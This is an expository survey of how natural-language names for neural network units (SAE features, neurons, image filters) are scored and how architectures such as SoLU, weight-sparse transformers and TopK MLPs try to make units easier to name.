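Each name's test used 100 passages that activate the feature (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that don't, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. With Llama as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

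Detection and fuzzing can give the same name very different scores. One feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…", and its name was roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information". In fuzzing, the judge recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb, and the name scored 0.9. In detection, the judge had to decide which whole passages would activate the feature. The name was too vague about context to help, and it scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

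The table gives median accuracies for units in the language model Gemma 2 9B.

| Units and names | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with randomly chosen names | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained, random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |

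These scores separate trained SAEs from untrained ones, but they may not show how much of the training mattered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in which one part, such as the decoder directions, stays at or near random values while the rest learns. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### A name as a yes/no rule

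On/off units suit detection and fuzzing because the name and the unit then give the same kind of answer. An input either fits the name or doesn't, and the unit either fires or doesn't. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the name that make the unit fire. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that fit the name. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

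which is high only if both are high.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the two kinds of error with a unit that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

If a unit responds to pets, precision alone can't show that the label "dog" is too narrow, and recall alone can't show that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad, which should lower the score. F1 and ordinary correlation passed. Recall alone failed, as did measures calculated only on a mix of a unit's strongest examples and random ones, the usual sample for simulation.

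Computing precision or recall for a graded unit requires choosing a cutoff, and the unit's name may fit its strong activations but not its weak ones. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes/no rule is still reasonable for SAE features because they are off almost everywhere. Predicting zero when a feature should be off, and its average active strength when it should be on, could capture most of the variation in its activations. A binary unit has only one active strength, so using the average loses no information.

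### Why rare units need very precise names

Suppose a name matches 90% of the inputs that make a unit fire and 5% of the inputs that leave it off. In a balanced test with 100 inputs of each kind, it matches 90 of the first and 5 of the second. Its precision is 90/95, or about 95%, and its F1 score is 0.92.

If the unit fires on one token in 1,000, a million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 firings and 999,000 non-firings. The name accepts 900 of the firings and 49,950 of the non-firings, so its precision is 900/50,850, or 1.8%. In general, for a unit with firing rate $p$, a name with recall $r$ that wrongly accepts a share $f$ of non-firings has

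$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

| Firing rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

Only the firing rate changes between rows, and the name and the unit are equally good in each. For the rarest unit, precision reaches 50% only if the name wrongly accepts at most about 0.09% of non-firings. A test with 100 non-firings is far too small to measure a rate that low. A name that wrongly accepts 1% of non-firings would accept none of the 100 more than a third of the time, yet its precision in ordinary text would be about 8%.

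The result also depends on what counts as one input. If the same unit fires independently at each token, about 3% of 32-token passages contain at least one firing. With the same error rates per passage, precision would be 37%. Low precision matters less to someone who wants a rough idea of what a unit responds to than to someone who uses the name to predict when it fires.

### Names based on the strongest activations

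Researchers often name units from their strongest activations alone. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, for example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini name each of 36,864 features from its top 16 examples, then arranged the features on a map by name. They report no scores for the names.

Paulo and colleagues found that names based only on the strongest examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for names based on examples from the whole activation range. For one feature, the strongest examples suggested a buffer, something that separates or protects. But examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which showed that the feature partly tracks spelling. A name that covered these too scored 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower name.

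Weak examples can also obscure a pattern. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and the name based on them scored 0.89 in detection. When given examples from the whole range, Llama wrote a vague name about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), unit names also tended to have higher precision than recall, because they described the strongest examples and missed weaker ones.

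Testing a name only on the strongest activations can't show whether the name is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most human studies ask whether a name matches the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which measures only recall. "Animal" would get a perfect score as a name for the pet unit, even though it also covers animals that aren't pets.

A binary unit has the same activation every time it fires, so its firings can't be ranked by strength. A random sample of them gives both the namer and the judge a representative picture of what switches the unit on.

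### Tests that are too easy

The inputs that leave a unit off matter just as much. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, but a test with random negatives (randomly chosen inputs that leave the unit off) would rarely reveal this. Suppose a million tokens contain "stop" 300 times, 60 of them after "don't" or "won't". The name's precision is then 20%. But a random sample of 100 non-firing tokens has only about a 2% chance of containing "stop", so the name will usually appear to have perfect precision.

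In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked for such errors in 300 of the GPT-2 names that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. They had a language model write sentences that fitted each name, and searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron but didn't fit its name. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron named "days of the week" stayed off in a sentence about Thursday and fired in one about Philadelphia. The original simulation scores were based on ten examples per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random, so these errors could easily go unnoticed.

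*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests names against negative examples that resemble the activating sentences. This harder test showed that existing methods tend to produce names that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. The paper also improves the names by splitting each into components and revising it repeatedly. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) inserts tokens into text to test whether supposed "reasoning" features respond to surface cues, and uses a language model to guide the search for counterexamples.

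Similar negatives show where a name fails, but they make up only a small part of ordinary text, so precision measured with them alone differs from precision in real use. Estimating precision in real use requires both similar and dissimilar negatives, weighted by how common each kind is.

Even an accurate name may fit many units. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had named by hand and found only 235 different names. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features, although some notes on these features added details such as "algebra contexts". Ordinary detection can't reveal the overlap because it tests each feature separately. McCann instead proposes asking the judge to distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that activate a similar one.

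The problem is somewhat smaller than the count of 101 suggests, because the features come from two language models and many layers, and features in different layers can reasonably share a name if they respond to the same thing. A shared name matters more when two features in the same layer fire on different texts and the name doesn't explain the difference.

### Averages that hide the busiest units

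Researchers usually summarise an SAE by the mean or median score of its features, which counts every feature equally however often it fires. Suppose a layer has 990 units that fire on one token in 10,000 and whose names score 0.9, and 10 units that fire on a fifth of all tokens and whose names score 0.55. The average score per unit is 0.90. But a typical token activates about two of the common units and usually none of the rare ones. Weighting each unit by its firing rate lowers the average to 0.57.

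The first average describes a unit picked at random from the layer. The second describes a unit picked from those active at a given moment, so it is the average someone needs to explain what a model is doing with a particular sentence.

### Units that are easier to describe by their effects

Some units have no simple description in terms of their inputs. EleutherAI found a feature that fires on a mixture of function words and punctuation, and Llama at first failed to produce an explanation for it. The feature's output direction raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word, so "promotes female pronouns" is a good description of its effect. But that description might score badly if it were used to predict which passages activate the feature.

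Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features from the network's weights, without collecting examples. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's representation of each input token to find which tokens tend to switch the feature on. They also compare its decoder direction with the weights that produce the model's output to find which tokens the feature promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence is concentrated on few tokens.

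The output version of this test classified about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models as semantic. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer. The spelling requirement also excludes features that promote related words with different spellings, such as the names of many sports. Their ablation experiment is stronger evidence that the method finds real effects. Switching off a semantic feature changed the model's score for the predicted token more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

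Features that fail the test may still be useful. Some influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without favouring any particular word. A name based on the text that activates such a feature can describe when it fires but not what it does.

Names can also come from a feature's weights. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe it in words. The fine-tuned model can then name features it was not trained on.

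### Training directly for a monosemanticity score

If a score measures how interpretable a unit is, training could try to raise it. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, do this for image models, using the same kind of score that Jacquier and colleagues used to evaluate their SAEs. It involves no names. For a unit whose activation on image $n$ is $a_n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

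$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m},$$

where $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a fixed image model. Pairs of images that both activate the unit strongly count most.

Comparing every pair is too slow for training. But if $\mathbf{h}_n$ is the image model's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, the numerator equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_n a_n\mathbf{h}_n\big\|^2-\sum_n a_n^2\Big),$$

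and the denominator simplifies in a similar way, so one pass through the images is enough. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add $\lambda$ times one minus the average score of the active units in each batch to the usual training loss. This lengthened one pass through the training data from 6.8 to 7.1 seconds, compared with 1,127 seconds for the pairwise version.

They tested four types of SAE on three image models. For a batch top-k SAE on the image model CLIP, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance reconstructed fell by less than one percentage point. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the score rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but reconstruction worsened more. Like Jacquier and colleagues, they also measured what they call purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of SAE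 type and model, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723.

Purity is a useful check because the loss never uses the class labels. But the image model still determines which images count as similar, and a model trained on labelled classes probably groups images partly by class. A unit could therefore score well by matching that model's categories, including any that people wouldn't recognise.

The score can also be high for a unit with a second meaning if the unit responds to that meaning only weakly. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten photographs of polar bears and 0.1 on ten photographs of food. If similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.2 between them, the unit scores 0.77. Rounding every nonzero activation up to 1 lowers the score to 0.53, because the food photographs then count as much as the bear photographs. Training could therefore raise a graded unit's score by weakening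 its response to food without eliminating that response. This effect doesn't seem to explain most of the gain in purity, because purity counts every activating image equally.

The score doesn't measure recall either. A unit that fires on two nearly identical photographs of a polar bear can score higher than one that fires on every polar bear in the collection, because a varied set of bears has a lower average similarity. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied the loss directly while fine-tuning image classifiers, the networks overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They added an extra layer to avoid this. In one comparison between units of the same rank, 2,837 images activated the ordinary network's unit and 73 activated the new network's. The 73 images look alike, but the unit could have missed hundreds of other images of the same thing without lowering its score.

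## Can a network's own neurons be trained to be easier to name?

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, they name the units of a second network that only approximates the original. They wouldn't need this approximation if training could make the original network's neurons easy to name. The best-known attempt to do this, from 2022, at first looked like a clear success, but the team behind it later lost confidence in how they had measured that success.

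### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models. Such models often use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies each pre-activation $x$ by approximately $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses the softmax function in place of the sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

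The multiplication is entry by entry. A sigmoid depends on one neuron's pre-activation, but softmax depends on the whole layer. Its values add up to 1, so one neuron's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. Elhage and colleagues give three examples with four neurons:

| Pre-activations | SoLU outputs, approximately |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

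In the first row, the two large values split almost all of the softmax between them, so each falls to about half its size, while the two small values fall from 1 to about 0.02. In the second row, a feature that relies on one neuron passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This difference was meant to make training line features up with individual neurons.

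SoLU makes neurons compete but doesn't limit how large their outputs can be. If one pre-activation is 40 and the rest are 0, the output is 40. A pre-activation of 4 can give an output of 4 or 2 depending on the other neurons, so SoLU has no fixed "on" value.

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with an extra LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

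### Judging a neuron in two minutes

To test whether the neurons were easier to name, three of the researchers examined 60 random neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text extracts in which it fired strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

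In models with 1 to 40 layers, raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, that gap is much too large to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may affect training differently in deep networks. The extra LayerNorm accounts for some of the benefit. A 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

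Some neurons also passed a second kind of check. One neuron in a one-layer model fires on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In such a model, a neuron's output weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. This neuron makes random-looking mixtures of upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely, as expected for a base64 neuron. In larger models, the researchers found three separate neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They found many early-layer neurons in SoLU models easy to understand, after making almost no progress with those in ordinary models.

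### How LayerNorm lets hidden features back in

LayerNorm can undo much of the suppression that SoLU performs. Dividing a whole layer by one number makes no difference to LayerNorm's output, because LayerNorm rescales the layer anyway. The denominator of softmax is such a number, so it cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}))=\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}\cdot e^{\mathbf{x}}).$$

Here are two sets of pre-activations, one concentrated in a single neuron and one spread over four. The last column leaves out any learned scaling.

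| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the largest activation in the first row is almost nine times the largest in the second. After LayerNorm, it is less than twice as large, and the spread-out pattern has returned to its original values. The evaluators looked at the activations in the middle column, but the rest of the network receives those in the last column.

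Elhage and colleagues suggest that their models therefore have two tiers of features. Features that line up with single neurons dominate whenever they are present. When none is present, features that are spread over many neurons reach the layer's output, because LayerNorm scales up the remaining activations. Someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and believe they understand the whole layer.

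To test this, they compared text examples from across each neuron's activation range, before and after LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, examples unrelated to left or right were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, as the two-tier explanation predicts. Other neurons seemed to show the same pattern. The sorting was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but the difference was large.

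They also read the performance results as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Discouraging features from sharing neurons made the models worse, and adding LayerNorm, which let features share neurons again, restored performance. But they had originally added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and both effects could explain some of the recovery.

### Why the authors stopped trusting the test

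In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become "more pessimistic" about their measure, which relies on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. These examples show only whether the neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. The team had hoped that neurons with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but later experiments made this seem less likely, especially once training pushes strong activations to have a single meaning. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for choosing between network designs. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team's later work on sparse autoencoders, uses examples from the full range of activations instead.

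SoLU is particularly likely to distort the results of this kind of test. It shrinks weak responses relative to strong ones, so a neuron can look easier to interpret while still responding to a second feature. One evaluator, who was less willing to overlook weak activations, found a larger benefit than the others did, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard may reveal a larger effect. But this evaluator also saw the activations before LayerNorm, where SoLU had made the weak ones hardest to notice.

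The study still showed that changing the architecture can make many neurons' strong responses easier to describe with almost no loss in performance, though the neurons may have more than one meaning.

### Deciding in advance what units should mean

SoLU leaves the network to choose which features get their own neurons. An alternative is to assign meanings before training, which Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, tried in speech recognition. They arranged each hidden layer's 1,024 units in a 32 × 32 grid and gave each of 46 English phones (speech sounds) a position on it, with acoustically similar phones close together. While the network processes phone $p$, the target for the unit at grid position $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ is

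$$g_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|\mathbf{s}_{ij}-\mathbf{s}_p\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{m,n}\exp\!\left(-\|\mathbf{s}_{mn}-\mathbf{s}_p\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

This is a smooth hump centred on the phone's position $\mathbf{s}_p$, with a width set by $\sigma$. The researchers divided each unit's activation by the total for the layer, so that the activations also formed a distribution, and penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the result:

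$$D=\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{\tilde h_{ij}}.$$

Here $\tilde h_{ij}$ is the unit's share of the layer's activation. The version that worked best first multiplied each activation by the size of the unit's outgoing weights, so that units with more influence on the next layer counted more.

The penalty slightly improved accuracy. The word error rate fell from 10.2% to 10.0% on recordings of Wall Street Journal text, from 10.7% to 10.3% on broadcast news, and from 58.2% to 57.2% on Javanese telephone speech. A stronger penalty made the grid match its targets more closely but eventually harmed recognition. On the Wall Street Journal development data, the error rate was 9.7% at the best strength and 10.6% at two and a half times that strength.

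The evidence on interpretability is a picture of one layer as the network processes the vowel "aa". The units near that vowel's position are the most active, which shows that the penalty worked but not that each unit has an accurate name. The best-performing hump was broad, with about 322 of the 1,024 units within one standard deviation of a phone's position. Since the grid has 46 phones, a typical unit lies that close to several of them. The method therefore gives meaning to regions of the grid but leaves individual units fairly unspecific. Part of the accuracy gain did not depend on the phones. A version that only encouraged neighbouring units to behave alike reached 10.1% on the Wall Street Journal test.

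### Giving each class a few image filters

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, let an image classifier choose its own features but limited how many could respond to each class. Their units are filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in an image. During training, they add up each filter's activation on the images of each class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals become that class's "elite", and all others pay a penalty for responding to it:

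$$R=\sum_i\sum_{j\notin E_{c_i}}\frac{D_j^{c_i}}{D_{(K)}^{c_i}}\,A_{ij}.$$

$A_{ij}$ is filter $j$'s average activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the image's class and $E_{c_i}$ is that class's elite. $D_j^{c}$ is the filter's running total for class $c$, and $D_{(K)}^{c}$ is the lowest total within the elite. The penalty per unit of activation is largest for filters whose totals are just below the elite's. If the lowest elite total is 100, each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the penalty for a filter with a total of 80, and 0.1 for one with a total of 10.

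Kasioumis and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image network already trained on ImageNet, using photographs of three kinds of road scene and six kinds of animal. To see whether the network became easier to describe, they labelled each filter after training as "active" if its activation was more than one standard deviation above the mean, and "inactive" otherwise. They then fitted a decision tree to predict the network's answers from these labels. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are active and filter B is not, the image shows a highway".

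| | Roads, ordinary | Roads, Elite BackProp | Animals, ordinary | Animals, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Rules' agreement with the network | 82.4% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Different filters in the rules | 44 | 12 | 54 | 26 |
| Number of rules | 56 | 36 | 63 | 32 |

The rules became shorter and agreed with the network more often, although they still disagreed with it on more than a quarter of animal images. Overall sparsity doesn't explain the whole improvement. On road scenes, an older penalty that holds average activations near a low target produced almost equally sparse activations, but the resulting rules used 19 filters and agreed with the network only 84.4% of the time. On animals, keeping only the largest activations gave a more accurate network (91.9%) and nearly the same agreement, but the rules used 48 filters.

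A short rule is useful only if someone can say what its filters detect. Kasioumis and colleagues show example images in which filters pick out compact regions, but they neither asked people to name the filters nor tested any names. A filter can also fire on many images even when each class uses only a few filters. Trees appear in all three kinds of road scene, and the researchers see it as an advantage that one tree filter can serve them all, but that filter would fire on a large share of the images.

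### Removing most of the connections

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2025 restrict a neuron's connections more than its activity. A neuron with few nonzero incoming weights can't combine many sources, and spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce nonzero weights. The researchers started with a dense network, in which all weights can be nonzero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

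They limited activations much less strictly, keeping the quarter with the largest absolute values at each point where they applied the limit. A neuron in such a layer is nonzero on a quarter of tokens on average, far more often than a typical SAE feature. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between predicting text and having simple circuits, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights also let the models keep more activations nonzero without their units becoming polysemantic.

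The main measure was the size of the circuit needed for a task, not whether people could name the neurons. For each of 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the researchers searched for the fewest units that could do the task with every other unit held at its average value, then counted the connections among them. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit badly damaged the full model's performance on the task.

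The researchers also spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what the units do. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the text so far. A longer list dilutes this average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the work, calls this "a terrible cost" and considers clean circuits worth the drawback of having to train new models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions.

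Small circuits can also misrepresent how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. The search rewards any small set of units that can do the task when the rest are frozen, even if the full model does it another way. Gao and colleagues had already reported that their circuits don't fully pass the strictest available test of faithfulness.

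### Naming single weights

If a neuron has only a few connections, we can try to name each one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

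One test of a rule removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If the rule is right, the model should perform almost as well as before. A second test kept the weight only where the rule doesn't hold, which should help very little. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on no more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are almost always true.

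| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. The sparse model had over six times as many reliably named weights as the dense one. Part of the gap arises because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes almost nothing, and a rule can't reliably predict a change too small to measure. The true share of nameable weights could be higher, because the rules mostly describe the current token and its neighbours and can't capture a condition such as "inside an open string".

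A neuron's name can hide finer structure. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mostly on numbers, so "detects digits" seems a good name. The rules for its nine nonzero incoming weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. These meanings are related, so the neuron isn't polysemantic in the usual sense, but a reader can't tell from the name which of these inputs made it fire.

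### Allowing eight active neurons out of 8,192

The most direct test so far of sparse activity in a language model's own neurons comes from Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*. They put the top-k rule of a sparse autoencoder inside the network:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x})\big).$$

In each of the main model's five layers, only eight of the 8,192 MLP neurons can be active on any token, so the average firing rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. As with SoLU, neurons compete, but those that lose are set to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot restore them.

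GPT-4o-mini named each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the examples that most strongly activated that neuron. It then used the name to judge whether the neuron fired in each of 20 new examples; the neuron was active in half of them.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, predicts text equally well | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
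| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Extra width helped a little, but most of the improvement came from sparsity. The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons at several activation levels and found a clear concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

The test picks active examples in proportion to their strength, so it favours strong activations. It also uses equal numbers of active and inactive examples, although the sparse model's neurons rarely fire. These biases affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between models, because the same test was applied to every model.

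Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure the cost of sparsity. The loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L}=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256 and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss about as much as making the layer 2.3 times wider lowers it. The main sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Very wide, very sparse layers also wasted neurons. At 8,192 neurons and eight active, 3.5% were dead even though the researchers restarted inactive neurons during training, and at 16,384 neurons the share rose to 22.9%.

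The models were trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These stories may contain few enough concepts for 8,192 neurons per layer to represent most of them separately. Broader text would require more neurons or more concepts per neuron, and nobody has yet shown how well names would describe the neurons of models trained on it.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to check what a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder recover. They trained both on one layer, giving each the same number of total and active units as the layer. They then compared each neuron's output direction with the closest one each method had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match exactly. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, so neither method recovered the nameable neurons exactly.

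### How much special training do neurons need?

Ordinary neurons may already be useful for interpretation without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons in an ordinary language model were enough to control its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. In a task where the model had to name the capital of a given city's state, small groups of neurons handled steps such as going from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. A small circuit leaves fewer neurons to explain, though those neurons may not have simple names.

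Ordinary neurons do less well with very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. They then checked whether the example that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. Transcoder features passed this test for 75.6% of the phrases, neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B for 20.1%, and neurons in dense models for almost none. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture of experts, which has many more neurons than a dense model but uses only some groups of them on each token. Its developers were not trying to make its neurons easier to name.

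## What does the strength of a feature's response tell us?

The name "Arabic script" describes when a feature should fire, but not how strongly. An ordinary SAE feature might have an activation of 0.5 on one token and 8 on another, and rounding both to 1 would erase the difference. Losing that difference matters little if it is mostly leakage from other concepts, which the name doesn't cover anyway, but it matters more if strength carries information, such as how much of a property is present, how likely it is to be present, or where it lies on a continuous scale.

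*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) points out that a stronger activation could reflect either more confidence that a property is present or more of that property. It also shows how one graded unit can carry three separate signals. If later units compute $x$, $2x-1$ and $5x-7$ from its activation $x$, the first is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. The rest of the network could then treat weak, medium and strong activations as unrelated signals.

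### Names fit weak responses less well

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured how well the name "Arabic script" fits one SAE feature at different strengths of response. A computer can easily recognise Arabic characters, so the researchers could check every token automatically.

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training text | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% |
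| Feature's activation above 5 | 98% |

For this feature, the strength of the response roughly indicates how likely the text is to be Arabic. If we rounded every nonzero activation to 1, the feature's name would be correct for 81% of its activations. Rounding only activations above 5 to 1, and the rest to 0, would raise this to 98%, but the unit would then miss Arabic text that activates it weakly. Weak activations are still informative because 25% of them occur on Arabic text, which is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training text.

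The rest of the network can use that confidence. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on each next token's score is roughly proportional to its activation. Suppose each unit of activation raises an Arabic token's score by 0.5. An activation of 1 then multiplies that token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 1.6, and an activation of 6 multiplies them by about 20. Rounding both activations to the same value would give the Arabic token too much probability in one case or too little in the other.

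To study more typical features, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals. One of the researchers scored examples from each interval without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The score depended partly on how well the examples fitted an overall explanation of the unit. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. Examples from intervals with stronger activations fitted the explanations better than examples from weaker ones.

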